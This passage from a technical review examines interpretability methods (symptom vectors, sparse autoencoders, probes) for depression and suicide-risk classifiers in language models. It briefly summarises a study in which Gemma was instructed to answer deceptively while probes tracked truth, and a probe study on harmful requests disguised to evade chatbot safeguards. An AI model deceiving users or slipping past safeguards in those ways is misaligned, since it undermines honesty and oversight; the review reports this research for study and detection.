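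If c = (10, 2.5), the coefficients are (−0.5, 1.5), because −0.5 × (10, 1) + 1.5 × (10, 2) = (10, 2.5). The negative coefficient means that the text lies beyond v₂ on the line from v₁ through v₂, not that the writer is cheerful.

A text at (10, *y*) gets a mood coefficient of 2 − *y* and a suicidality coefficient of *y* − 1, so any change in *y* that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The correction removes only the overlap between the vectors, so the coefficients can still be strongly correlated, even though Zhu and colleagues call them "decorrelated". In the toy case, they are perfectly negatively correlated.

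The correction also makes the coefficients sensitive to small changes in the text's vector. Moving the text from (10, 1.5) to (10, 1.6) changes its vector by about 1% of its length, but changes each coefficient by 20%, from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6). The worst-case sensitivity grows with the square root of the condition number of *G*, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. The condition number is 418 in the toy case and 14,612 for the real symptom vectors, so the worst-case sensitivity is about six times as high for the real vectors.

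The pseudoinverse, which Zhu and colleagues present as the remedy, is identical to the ordinary inverse whenever a matrix has one. A condition number of 14,612 would be large for a measuring instrument, but standard software working in double precision, as theirs did, would invert the matrix without difficulty. *G*⁺ therefore gives the same coefficients as *G*⁻¹, with the same sensitivity. To reduce that sensitivity, the researchers would have to discard the weakest direction or penalise large coefficients, and either would change the results.

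Another option is to subtract the shared component first. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, did this for 21 emotions by subtracting their average vector from each one. This matters for this family of models because the one-billion-parameter Gemma-3 base model scored 0.997 for anisotropy in Jeong's data, where 1 means that all activations point the same way. If Zhu and colleagues subtracted the average of their three symptom vectors, the remainders would add up to zero, so any two would determine the third. *G* would then have no inverse, and the pseudoinverse would be necessary.

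### What the held-out passages scored

The excerpts used to build the vectors have median coefficients of 0.77 to 1.01 on their own axis and close to zero on most others, as expected. This is nearly guaranteed by how the vectors are built. The mood vector, for example, is an average of the mood excerpts' activations and has coefficients of exactly (1, 0, 0), so the excerpts' coefficients must average to the same values. The 423 held-out passages are a better test because they weren't used to build the vectors. The table gives their median coefficients, with the range of the middle half in brackets.

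| Clinicians' label | Mood axis | Somatic axis | Suicidality axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | −0.08 (−0.33 to 0.15) | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.33) | 0.85 (0.66 to 1.08) |
| Somatic | −0.64 (−1.04 to −0.33) | 0.74 (0.61 to 0.88) | 0.91 (0.58 to 1.28) |
| Suicidality | −0.74 (−1.30 to −0.28) | 0.34 (0.23 to 0.46) | 1.40 (0.95 to 1.89) |

In each column, the matching group scores highest, and Zhu and colleagues take this as their main evidence that the vectors generalise. Across the rows, however, the typical mood passage scores slightly below zero on mood and 0.85 on suicidality, and somatic passages also have a higher median on suicidality than on their own axis. At least half of the mood passages must have scored 0.66 or more on suicidality and 0.15 or less on mood, so a tool that reported each passage's highest coefficient would raise many false alarms about suicide.

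The toy case shows how both readings can be true. Suppose that memoirs and forum posts differ from questionnaires in a way that adds 1 to the second number of every text. A mood text is then at (10, 2) and scores (0, 1), while a suicidality text is at (10, 3) and scores (−1, 2). Each text still scores higher than the other on its own axis, but all four scores are wrong. A shift like this is probably at least part of what happened. If so, the coefficients can be used to compare passages from similar sources, but a single passage's coefficients can't be taken literally.

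The coefficients also don't measure severity. Zhu and colleagues don't report the sum of the three coefficients, but the medians add up to 0.99 for mood passages, 1.01 for somatic passages and 1.00 for suicidality passages. This calculation is rough because medians don't necessarily add up the way averages do, but three totals this close to 1 are unlikely to be a coincidence. The shared component explains them. In the toy case, the coefficients have to sum to 1 to reproduce the 10, whatever the second number is.

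If the total is roughly fixed, the coefficients are like relative shares. Someone whose low mood, insomnia and suicidal thoughts all became twice as bad could not score twice as high on all three axes. The clinical excerpts also couldn't have anchored a severity scale, because the researchers removed the severity ratings from the questionnaires when preparing the text. They list calibration to an absolute scale as future work. An easy first check would be to project unrelated text, such as recipes. If its coefficients also sum to about 1, the total carries no information about depression.

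The ranking down the columns has a weakness too, because the groups came from different mixtures of sources.

| Clinicians' label | *Darkness Visible* | *Handbook of Depression* | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | 33 | 108 | 0 |
| Somatic | 11 | 42 | 88 |
| Suicidality | 13 | 22 | 106 |

The share of Reddit posts rises from 0% in the mood group to 62% in the somatic group and 75% in the suicidality group. In the same order, median scores rise on the suicidality axis and fall on the mood axis. Differences between a textbook and a forum could therefore produce both rankings without any contribution from symptoms. The somatic result is the most convincing of the three because these differences can't so easily explain why the somatic group, with the middle share of Reddit posts, scores highest on its axis by a wide margin. Comparing symptom groups within the Reddit posts alone, or within the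 *Handbook* alone, would largely separate the effect of symptoms from that of the source.

The vectors may also respond to particular words more than to symptoms. All eight suicidality excerpts contain "death", "dead", "suicide" or "suicidal". *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the general problem with an example from grammar, where a probe that seems to detect grammatical categories may instead detect words that tend to belong to them. Testing the suicidality vector on passages that express a wish to die without any of these words, and on passages that use the words about something else, such as a dead phone battery, would help show whether it responds to the symptom or the words.

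### Depression or unhappiness?

The three coefficients mean little for text unrelated to depression, so Zhu and colleagues first screen it out. The screen uses a depression vector, which is the average of the three symptom vectors minus the average over nine cheerful passages from sources including Tolstoy, classical Chinese poetry and the US Constitution. A passage's depression score is the cosine similarity between its average activation and this vector.

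The researchers compared the 423 held-out passages with 423 descriptions of happy moments from HappyDB, a crowdsourced collection. The AUROC was 0.789, so a random passage about depression outscored a random happy moment 79% of the time. The median score was 0.229 for the passages and 0.218 for the happy moments, and nearly all scores fell between 0.18 and 0.25. The researchers say the score separates the two collections but can't reliably classify single passages. That is a problem for their proposed pipeline, which would use the score to decide whether a piece of speech should get symptom scores.

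It's also unclear what the vector detects. Happy moments and passages about depression differ in valence (how positive or negative they are), so any direction for general unhappiness would separate them. A direction for clinical prose might also separate them, because all the excerpts on the depressive side of the vector came from clinical instruments, while the cheerful excerpts came mostly from literature and oratory, and 172 of the 423 held-out passages came from a clinical textbook.

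The two happy moments with the highest depression scores were "Their sore throat cleared up" and "They went shopping". Zhu and colleagues note that both are emotionally neutral. Such vectors may have trouble with neutral text in general. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (2026) reports that neutral texts differed from both positive and negative ones in ways that the line between the two did not capture, so their position along that line may partly reflect something other than sentiment.

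Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues provide evidence that language models represent depressive expression as related to negative sentiment but partly distinct from it. In each of five models, they found the 20 main directions along which activations varied for sentiment and the 20 main directions for depressive expression. The overlap between the two sets was 0.22 to 0.33, where 0 means the sets are at right angles and 1 means they are identical. Each set's overlap with the directions for political leaning was at most 0.18. The directions specific to depressive expression could partly reflect topic and wording.

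They also found that a depression direction depends heavily on the comparison used to build it. They contrasted symptom sentences with three alternatives: flourishing, ordinary functioning, and an explicit statement that the symptom is absent. They then measured how much of the same contrast each direction captured for kinds of symptom not used to build it. A single direction captured only 20% to 34% of the contrast with flourishing. It captured 68% to 89% of the contrast with explicit absence in four models, and 29% in the fifth. The high figures may partly reflect negation, because the denials typically contain "not" and a direction for negation would carry over from one symptom to the next. The low figures are directly relevant here because joyful literature is closest to the flourishing condition. The difference between depression and happiness seems to vary too much from symptom to symptom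 for one direction to summarise it well.

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) shows what better controls would look like. To find a direction for pain that would not simply detect bad things, the researchers contrasted five kinds of painful situation with five controls, which included fear, anger and disgust, bad news, and harmless bodily sensations. They then removed the components of the resulting direction that accounted for half the variation among the control sentences. The remaining direction separated new pain sentences from the controls with an AUROC of at least 0.91 in all 25 models, using the more naturally worded version of the data. Sentences about painless injuries scored between the pain sentences and the other controls.

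For depression, the equivalent controls would be grief, anxiety, anger, ordinary bad news and clinical descriptions of other illnesses. Removing a single valence direction would not be enough. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports that removing such a direction from Qwen3-4B lowered the AUROC of a retrained sentiment probe only from 0.909 to 0.907. Valence is spread over many directions, so a depression vector could still respond to it after one is removed.

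### The cost of removing "I"

In a pilot experiment, Zhu and colleagues found that text from PROCEED occupied its own region of activation space, regardless of the symptom it described, because it consisted of bullet-point lists. To remove such artefacts, they had another language model, Claude Opus 4, rewrite every excerpt as prose about a third person, and checked the results. Format, grammar and pronouns then differed much less between sources.

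The same step removed first-person pronouns, the best-known marker of depression, so the study can't show whether Gemma represents self-focus. That loss is modest because the marker is weak. Losing the distinction between writers' own symptoms and other people's is more serious. "I haven't slept for weeks" and "My sister hasn't slept for weeks" could both become "They haven't slept for weeks", and no later analysis could recover whose symptom it was.

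Rewriting can even make a general statement about an illness look like a personal report. A sentence from the *Handbook* that began "Individuals with depression exhibit cognitive deficits" became "They exhibit cognitive deficits", which reads like a description of particular people. The *Handbook* supplied 108 of the 141 held-out mood passages, so most of them come from experts describing depression rather than people living with it.

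Other models do respond to the difference between first and third person. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote first-person and third-person versions of their sentences, and their pain direction responded more weakly to someone else's pain than to the speaker's. Mistakes about whose distress a text describes are also common in practice. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found that their probes' false alarms on one data set were mostly mental health advocacy, posts with content warnings, and descriptions of another person's crisis.

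A detector receives text in the first person, so vectors built from third-person prose might not work on it. Rewriting each patient's words with a second model would add that model's errors to the score. Writing every symptom description in several formats, and in both first and third person, would prevent the vectors from capturing format instead of symptoms while keeping the information about whose symptoms they are.

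### Readable is not the same as used

Even a perfect symptom vector would support only the first claim on the ladder, that the information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that an outside observer can read but no later step uses.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in Gemma-2-9B in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They took an existing probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the model's activations, and told the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 features were in the top 100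 of both rankings.

They then removed features and checked whether the answers flipped. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones. Much of what the probe measured was real information about the input that had little to do with the model's answer.

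Other experiments also show that information a probe can read may have little influence on a model's output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer in 74% of cases where the model had given a wrong one. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), a probe-like method could read relations between broader and narrower concepts from all four models tested, but the directions it found in Qwen3 14B had little influence on the words that model predicted. A result from a single model, such as Gemma-3-27B, is therefore a poor guide to what other models use.

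*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although a probe could recover little about the count. If depression detectors behave similarly, the layer where symptoms separate best could be the wrong place to look for the computation that determines the model's answer.

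A direction can also be hard to find simply because the information may not lie along a single one. Among the four models that Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros studied, Gemma-3-4B had the best or nearly the best probe on both data sets. But its self-harm and control posts overlapped the most when projected onto the line between the two groups' averages (d = 0.71 on one data set, compared with up to 1.26 for the other models). A probe can combine weak signals from thousands of dimensions, while a difference between two averages gives only one line. Symptom vectors are also built from averages, so they could miss part of what a Gemma model represents.

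Finding out what a model uses requires intervening on it, but even a successful intervention can be hard to interpret. When Ravenda and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at its calibrated strength, it correctly rejected more irrelevant posts (5,136, up from 4,345) and correctly accepted slightly fewer relevant ones (830, down from 849). At a higher strength, it correctly accepted only 322 relevant posts. Steering in the opposite direction made it accept far too many irrelevant posts. Much of the effect therefore looks like a change in how readily the model answers "1" (relevant), which would not require any representation of a symptom.

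Testing whether the symptom vectors of Zhu and colleagues affect Gemma's ratings would require asking it to rate each symptom, changing the activations along one axis, and checking whether only the matching rating changes. Adding or removing the whole vectors would not work, because each consists mostly of a component that all text shares. Removing the mood vector would also remove nearly all of the somatic and suicidality vectors, along with much of what the model needs to process any text. The experiment would have to use the small differences between the vectors, which are the part estimated least precisely from the 51 excerpts.

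## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

Symptom vectors can only measure what researchers decide to look for. Zhu and colleagues chose mood, somatic symptoms and suicidality in advance, so their method would not reveal whether a model relies on something else, such as the names of antidepressants. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features without labels or a preset list of concepts, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

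### Superposition

An activation is a list of numbers that are hard to interpret individually, because a language model spreads information about a concept such as "anxiety" over many numbers, and each number helps to represent many concepts, as Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) explain in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

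Suppose a network has two dimensions but must represent three features: insomnia, guilt and football. It can represent them as directions 120 degrees apart, with insomnia at (1, 0), guilt at (−0.5, 0.87) and football at (−0.5, −0.87). A text about insomnia alone produces the activation (1, 0), whose dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If we set the negative values to zero, only insomnia remains.

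A text about both insomnia and guilt produces (0.5, 0.87), the sum of their directions. The dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so we recover the right two concepts but at half strength. If all three concepts are present, their directions sum to (0, 0), and we can't distinguish the text from one about none of them. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are present at a time. This may be a problem for symptoms of depression, because they tend to occur together.

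### From activation to features and back

An SAE tries to undo superposition. The one that Ghanadian and colleagues trained takes in an activation *x* of 768 numbers and has 4,096 features. Its encoder computes how active each feature *i* is:

f(i) = ReLU(w(i) · x + b(i))

Here *w(i)* and *b(i)* are learned weights and a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the sparse code, a list of 4,096 numbers of which nearly all should be zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the code:

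x̂ = c + f(1)d(1) + f(2)d(2) + … + f(4096)d(4096)

The vector *d(i)* is the feature's direction in activation space, and *c* is a constant. Training adjusts all these quantities to reduce the loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ[f(1)‖d(1)‖ + … + f(4096)‖d(4096)‖]

The first term measures the SAE's error in rebuilding the activation. The second penalises the SAE for using many features or using them strongly, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions. Some newer SAEs have no penalty and keep only the *k* most active features for each token.

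The penalty can also make an SAE merge concepts that the network represents separately. In the two-dimensional example, an SAE could rebuild (0.5, 0.87) from an insomnia feature and a guilt feature, each at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. It could also learn a single "insomnia with guilt" feature that points at (0.5, 0.87) and rebuilds the activation equally well for a penalty of λ. If most people in the training data who report insomnia also report guilt, the merged feature gives a lower average penalty. An SAE trained on posts by depressed people might therefore learn features for common combinations of symptoms even if the network represents each symptom separately.

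Sparse autoencoders don't label the features they find, so researchers usually collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly (the top 100 posts, in the study by Ghanadian and colleagues) and look for what they have in common. Another language model can also propose a description by comparing texts where the feature has high and low values. Researchers can test the description by having a model use it to annotate other texts and comparing the annotations with the feature's actual values.

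Feature names can be subjective. Metzger and colleagues describe a hypothetical feature that responds to "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", which one physician might label "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". A bigger problem is that a feature's strongest activations are not typical of it. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, show a feature of a news classifier whose strongest activations are all on nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones are on words such as "troops" and "threat" in stories about other conflicts. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* makes a similar criticism of a well-known feature named after the Golden Gate Bridge, which usually activates on text unrelated to the bridge. Likewise, a feature named "suicidal intent" from its top posts could mostly activate weakly on sad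 posts in general.

### Depression as a topic and as a state

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists a GPT-2 Small feature labeled "references to depression and related mental health conditions". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini generated the label automatically. The feature comes from an SAE with 49,152 features, trained on activations from layer 8. It is active on about 0.01% of tokens, or roughly 300 of the 3.1 million tokens in the web text sampled for the page.

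The page also shows which next words the feature's direction would make more likely if it were fed straight to the output layer. The top ones include "relapse", "depression", "symptoms", "diagnosis" and "medication". These words would fit a health article or a leaflet about antidepressants. A depressed person might use them too, but could equally write that they haven't left the house since Tuesday and can't see the point.

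The feature is accurately labeled "references to depression" rather than "depressed writer". But someone who found a similar feature in a classifier could easily mistake it for evidence that the classifier detects depression. Four invented sentences show how to test which of the two a feature detects.

| | Writer describes being depressed | Writer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions depression | My depression is back and I can't get out of bed. | The clinic runs a course on depression. |
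| Doesn't mention it | I can't get out of bed and I don't see the point. | The clinic runs a course on pottery. |

A feature for the topic should respond to the top row, and a feature for the writer's state should respond to the left column. The posts that activate either feature most strongly might well resemble the one in the top left, so reading them won't distinguish the two. The top-right and bottom-left sentences will, because only one of the features should respond to each. A proper test would need many such sets, because sentences can also differ in irrelevant ways.

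### What a missing feature means

*pSAE-chiatry* (2024), an early search for psychiatric features, used SAEs and psychiatric expertise to look for features related to suicide, mania and psychosis across the layers of Gemma-2-2B. It found 29 features for suicide and 42 for sadness. These totals are sums over about 25 layers, so the suicide features average little more than one per layer. Some of them may be the same feature at successive stages of processing, so the totals probably overstate the variety of concepts.

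One suicide feature responded more strongly to prompts about suicide than to prompts about homicide, so it is unlikely to be a feature for death or violence in general, although it could still be responding to the word "suicide". Strengthening a suicide feature also changed Gemma's behaviour, but this kind of steering test doesn't show that the model uses the feature to recognise a suicidal person.

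The search found no features for mania or paranoia, which the author took to suggest critical gaps in the model's ability to handle complex psychiatric symptoms. This conclusion is much weaker than the positive findings, because SAEs can miss most of what a network represents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features packed into 100 dimensions, with some features far more frequent than others, as in real text. Three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally look like a reasonable result.

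The features they recovered were almost exclusively the most frequent ones. Learning a feature that helps on one token in a hundred reduces an SAE's training loss more than learning one that helps on one token in a hundred thousand. Sadness is presumably much more common than mania in the text used to train SAEs, so a search could easily find dozens of sadness features and no mania features even in a model that represents both. Artificial activations are simpler than real ones, so the percentages may not hold for real activations, but the bias towards frequent concepts probably does.

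A feature may also exist but fail to activate on much of the text it should respond to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, took the texts that activated each feature, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with clear meanings, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges reviewed a sample of the texts that failed to activate their feature and rated 79% of them as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. The failures were therefore mostly due to the features rather than to poorly matched texts.

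Only 6% of the clear features were this unreliable, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded 79% of the features they sampled. The excluded features were either too rare to yield 15 examples in two million tokens or didn't respond reliably to shortened versions of their own examples. A mania feature might well have been excluded for one of these reasons. SAEs with more features also had lower average sensitivity, so using a larger SAE is not a simple remedy.

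Part of the reason is feature absorption. When a general feature and a more specific one both apply, activating both incurs a larger sparsity penalty than activating one, so the SAE can learn to leave the general one off. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that stays inactive when an "algebra" feature is active. Similarly, a "sadness" feature might stay inactive on posts about bereavement because a "grief" feature activates instead. A researcher who removed the "sadness" feature and saw no change on those posts could wrongly conclude that the classifier did not use sadness.

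A better way to find out whether Gemma-2-2B represents mania would be to train a probe to distinguish descriptions of mania from closely matched descriptions of other states, such as excitement or ordinary busyness. If the probe worked on new text, the information would be present in the model's activations, whether or not an SAE had a feature for it.

### Two classifiers of suicide risk

Ghanadian and colleagues trained two versions of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, to detect suicidal ideation. They trained the first on the University of Maryland Reddit Suicidality Dataset, in which annotators rated users' suicide risk on a four-point scale based on their posts, mostly from the SuicideWatch forum. They trained the second on an augmented data set that combined 30% of this data with ChatGPT-written posts on topics that rarely appear in the original, such as immigration.

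The researchers wanted to know whether the added variety gave the second model clearer internal representations of risk factors. For each topic, they averaged each feature's activation over the posts, which gave a list of 4,096 averages. They made a similar list for Reddit posts unrelated to suicide and calculated the cosine distance between the two. This distance is 0 if the same features are active in the same proportions and 1 if the two sets of posts activate entirely different features. The table shows 8 of the 13 topics.

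| Topic | Original model | Augmented model |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship problems | 0.178 | 0.513 |
| Financial crisis | 0.213 | 0.524 |
| Family issues | 0.199 | 0.466 |
| Anxiety | 0.049 | 0.268 |
| Immigration | 0.015 | 0.199 |
| Education | 0.077 | 0.125 |
| Hopelessness | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| Unemployment | 0.903 | 0.824 |

The distance increased for 11 of the 13 topics. Ghanadian and colleagues conclude that augmentation makes the representations more structured and easier to interpret. They suggest that hopelessness did not improve because it overlaps with other risk factors, and that unemployment had little room to improve.

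A difference in writing style could explain part of the increase. ChatGPT wrote all the posts on the 13 topics, while real Reddit users wrote all the baseline posts. The augmented model was also trained on many ChatGPT posts, so it had more opportunity to learn their style. Such a difference can be as shallow as punctuation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that a single feature, which responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, could distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUROC of 0.82. It could do so because the ChatGPT texts there usually ended with a full stop, while the human ones more often ended with a space.

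The table offers some support for this explanation. In the original model, the distance for immigration was only 0.015, so neither the topic nor ChatGPT's style made much difference there. In the augmented model, every topic had a distance of at least 0.125, as we would expect if that model had learned something that all the ChatGPT posts share. The shared property could be style, but it could also be suicidal content, because the ChatGPT posts concern suicide and the baseline posts do not. A model that had only become better at recognising suicidal content would also show larger distances for every topic.

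Neither explanation easily accounts for how much the gains differ between topics. Relationship problems gained 0.334 and education only 0.048, although ChatGPT wrote about both. Some of the improvement is therefore probably specific to the topics. Comparing ChatGPT's posts about relationships with its posts about other topics would be a fairly simple way to isolate that part, since the style and the subject of suicide would stay roughly constant.

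The method has other weaknesses. Ghanadian and colleagues say in one place that they combined the tokens of a post by taking each feature's maximum activation, and in another that they averaged the activations. If they took the maximum, a difference in length between ChatGPT and Reddit posts could change the distances, because a longer post gives every feature more chances to activate strongly. They also assigned each feature to the topic where its average activation was highest, and observed that topics such as perfectionism had more features in the augmented model. But this procedure assigns every feature to a topic, even a feature that responds to commas. With 4,096 features and about 14 topics, each topic would get almost 300 features on average even if no feature were related to any topic.

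The largest gains are also for circumstances rather than symptoms. Relationship problems and debt can contribute to suicide risk, but a person can have either without being depressed. Hopelessness, which is closer to the core of depression, became slightly less distinct. The researchers report a gain of 0.092 for depression itself, modest compared with the gain for relationship problems. Most of the improvement is therefore in topics that don't meet the working test of "clinically meaningful", although it could still help the model handle posts about neglected topics.

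Ghanadian and colleagues did not intervene on the features, and it is also uncertain whether these can affect the classifier's score at all. The researchers trained the SAE on the activations of all tokens in the last layer because they considered these closest to the decision. But ALBERT's standard classification head uses only the first token's final vector, and no attention takes place after the last layer. If these classifiers have the standard head, a feature's activation on the word "divorce" in the last layer cannot affect the score. The model may have copied the same information to the first token earlier, but taking the maximum activation over the whole post doesn't show whether it did.

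A causal test would therefore have to use activations at the first token, or an SAE trained a few layers earlier, where attention can still move information to that token. Researchers could then ablate a feature by subtracting its contribution, f(i)d(i), from the activations, and compare the effect on the score with that of removing random features of similar strength. If removing the "relationship problems" feature lowered scores as much for posts about burglaries as for posts about break-ups, the feature would be misnamed or its effect would not be specific to relationship problems.

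### Linking features to predictions and mistakes

With thousands of features, researchers need a way to choose which ones to test causally. Kerrigan and colleagues built a tool called SAEfarer for this purpose and demonstrated it on a BERT model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Their SAE has 6,144 features, of which at most eight can be active on any token.

For each feature, SAEfarer collects all the articles in which at least one token activates it and counts them by their true category and by the category the model predicted. A user can rank the features by any combination of the two, such as the share of articles that the model labelled Business but that were Sci/Tech. The top-ranked feature is the one most closely associated with that mistake.

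The same approach would suit a depression classifier, because it could reveal patterns of error that a single accuracy figure would not. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 5% of all posts, but 30% of the posts that activate one feature (60 of 200). If those posts were about a relative's depression, that would suggest the classifier fails to identify whose symptoms a post describes. Another feature might be associated with missed cases, such as people who report exhaustion and pain but never mention their mood.

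Kerrigan and colleagues tested the tool with five PhD students who work on interpretability. The students generally found the rankings helpful but wanted to see whole articles instead of short snippets, because without the full text they couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or the article had the wrong label. This would be a bigger problem in depression detection, where the label often comes from a questionnaire, and a post that looks like a false alarm may come from someone whose depression the questionnaire missed. Some students also doubted the quality of the SAE because they found features they couldn't interpret or whose behaviour they couldn't reproduce with their own text.

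The rankings count a feature as active no matter how weakly it responds, even though weak activations tend to be the least meaningful. The rankings also show only correlation, as the researchers acknowledge. A feature for family members might be common in false alarms because it causes the errors, or because people who write about their families also tend to write long, emotional posts. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to remove the feature or edit the posts.

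Another option is to make the features part of the detector, so that it has to use them to reach its decision. Hu, Song and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Sparse Representations to Behavioral Insights for Multimodal Depression Assessment* with BehavDep, a system that assesses people from video and audio. An SAE compresses each video into a few active features, and a further learned step scores these features against a fixed list of behaviours associated with depression, such as long pauses and low eye contact. The final prediction depends on these scores. In a collection of social media videos, BehavDep identified depressed users with 83.3% accuracy, compared with 77.2% without the SAE.

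In this design, the concept scores certainly affect the prediction, whereas the features of an SAE added to a finished model might not. It is less certain that the concepts are named correctly, because the step that matches features to behaviours is learned, and the detector's training labels record only whether each person is depressed. A score called "low eye contact" could therefore increase for other reasons, and checking it would require people to watch the videos and rate eye contact. Researchers can reduce this problem by training an autoencoder on symptom labels, so that particular features have to follow particular symptoms.

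### Are sparse autoencoders worth the trouble?

Researchers disagree about how useful SAEs are, and some of the most critical results come from people who had worked on them extensively. If SAE features correspond to a network's real concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should do well, especially with little data or unfamiliar text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 data sets, with tasks ranging from recognising happy tweets to identifying basketball players. They trained probes on SAE features of Gemma-2-9B and compared them with probes trained directly on its activations.

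The SAE probes beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of the data sets, and adding them to a researcher's available methods slightly lowered performance on average. They did not help even when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. Features can also be narrow. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but reached only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. A feature for insomnia could similarly detect the word "insomnia" but miss "lying awake till four".

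SAE probes looked better when they used each feature's highest value over the whole text, as Ghanadian and colleagues did, instead of its value at the last token. They then beat plain probes on 19.6% of data sets, but those plain probes used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the plain probes use the whole text too, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, then tested them on new kinds of requests, including ones disguised to get past the chatbot's safeguards. Plain probes were nearly perfect. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, while about 20 features could fit it but did noticeably worse than plain probes on the new requests. Plain probes also did worse when the researchers applied them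 to the SAE's rebuilt activations instead of the originals, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

Other critics question whether features reflect anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomized models' activations. In many cases, particularly with larger models, automatic descriptions of the features were about as accurate as for the trained models. Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network but fixed part of the SAE at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and were about as good for editing the model's knowledge (0.73 compared with 0.72).

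Even a random network turns the word "depressed" into much the same vector every time, so an SAE can learn a feature that responds to the word and is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented something more abstract.

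A feature that responds to words like "depressed" and "hopeless" is poor evidence that a classifier has learned anything about depression. Researchers could train one SAE on a copy of the classifier with random weights and another on the model before it was trained to detect depression. A feature that appears in neither is more likely to be a result of training the model to detect depression. The evidence would be stronger still if the feature responded to the same symptom in sentences that share no words.

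Emotions may also be harder for SAEs to separate than other subjects. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) measured how differently each unit of a model responds to different concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. For news topics, the average rose from 0.366 in Gemma-2-2B's own neurons to 0.709 in the features of a large SAE. For emotions, it rose only from 0.322 to 0.446, the smallest gain in any of the five data sets. Low mood, anxiety and anger could easily still share features, which would be a serious problem for distinguishing depression from general distress.

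Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply that the negative results come from tasks where researchers already know which concept they want. A method trained on labelled examples naturally does better on those tasks. They argue that the strength of SAEs is discovering concepts nobody thought to specify, such as what makes people click on a headline. An SAE gives researchers a long but manageable list of candidate concepts, from which they can pick the ones that predict the outcome.

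Unreliable features do less harm in this kind of work. Once researchers have used a feature to identify a concept, they can annotate the texts for that concept directly and check whether it predicts the outcome. They no longer need the feature, so it doesn't matter much if it missed a third of the relevant texts. Peng and colleagues mention health research as a promising area, both for finding patterns in clinical notes and for uncovering illegitimate cues in predictive models.

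Smith and colleagues partly agree. Using SAE features, they quickly found that the harmful and harmless requests in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and they cleaned the data before the final comparison. But Kantamneni and colleagues showed that ordinary probes can also expose such problems. They ran a probe over a large collection of text, looked at where it responded most strongly, and found the same reliance on punctuation that the SAE had revealed. An SAE still has the advantage of listing many cues separately, while a probe mixes them into a single direction.

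Depression research involves both kinds of task. The DSM-5 symptoms are known in advance, and clinicians can label examples of them, so a plain probe is better for testing whether a classifier represents insomnia or guilt. An SAE seems most likely to be worth using to find irrelevant cues that the classifier might have picked up from its training data, such as a drug's name, a forum's habitual greeting or a chatbot's full stops, because nobody can list all of these in advance.

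## Tracing a circuit through a depression classifier

Probes and sparse autoencoders can suggest what information a classifier holds at a given layer. To learn how the classifier turns that information into a score, researchers have to change activations and follow the effects from one component to the next. This section proposes a procedure for doing so. Researchers have used its steps on other tasks, but apparently nobody has carried out the whole procedure on a depression classifier.

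1. Choose one narrow behaviour.
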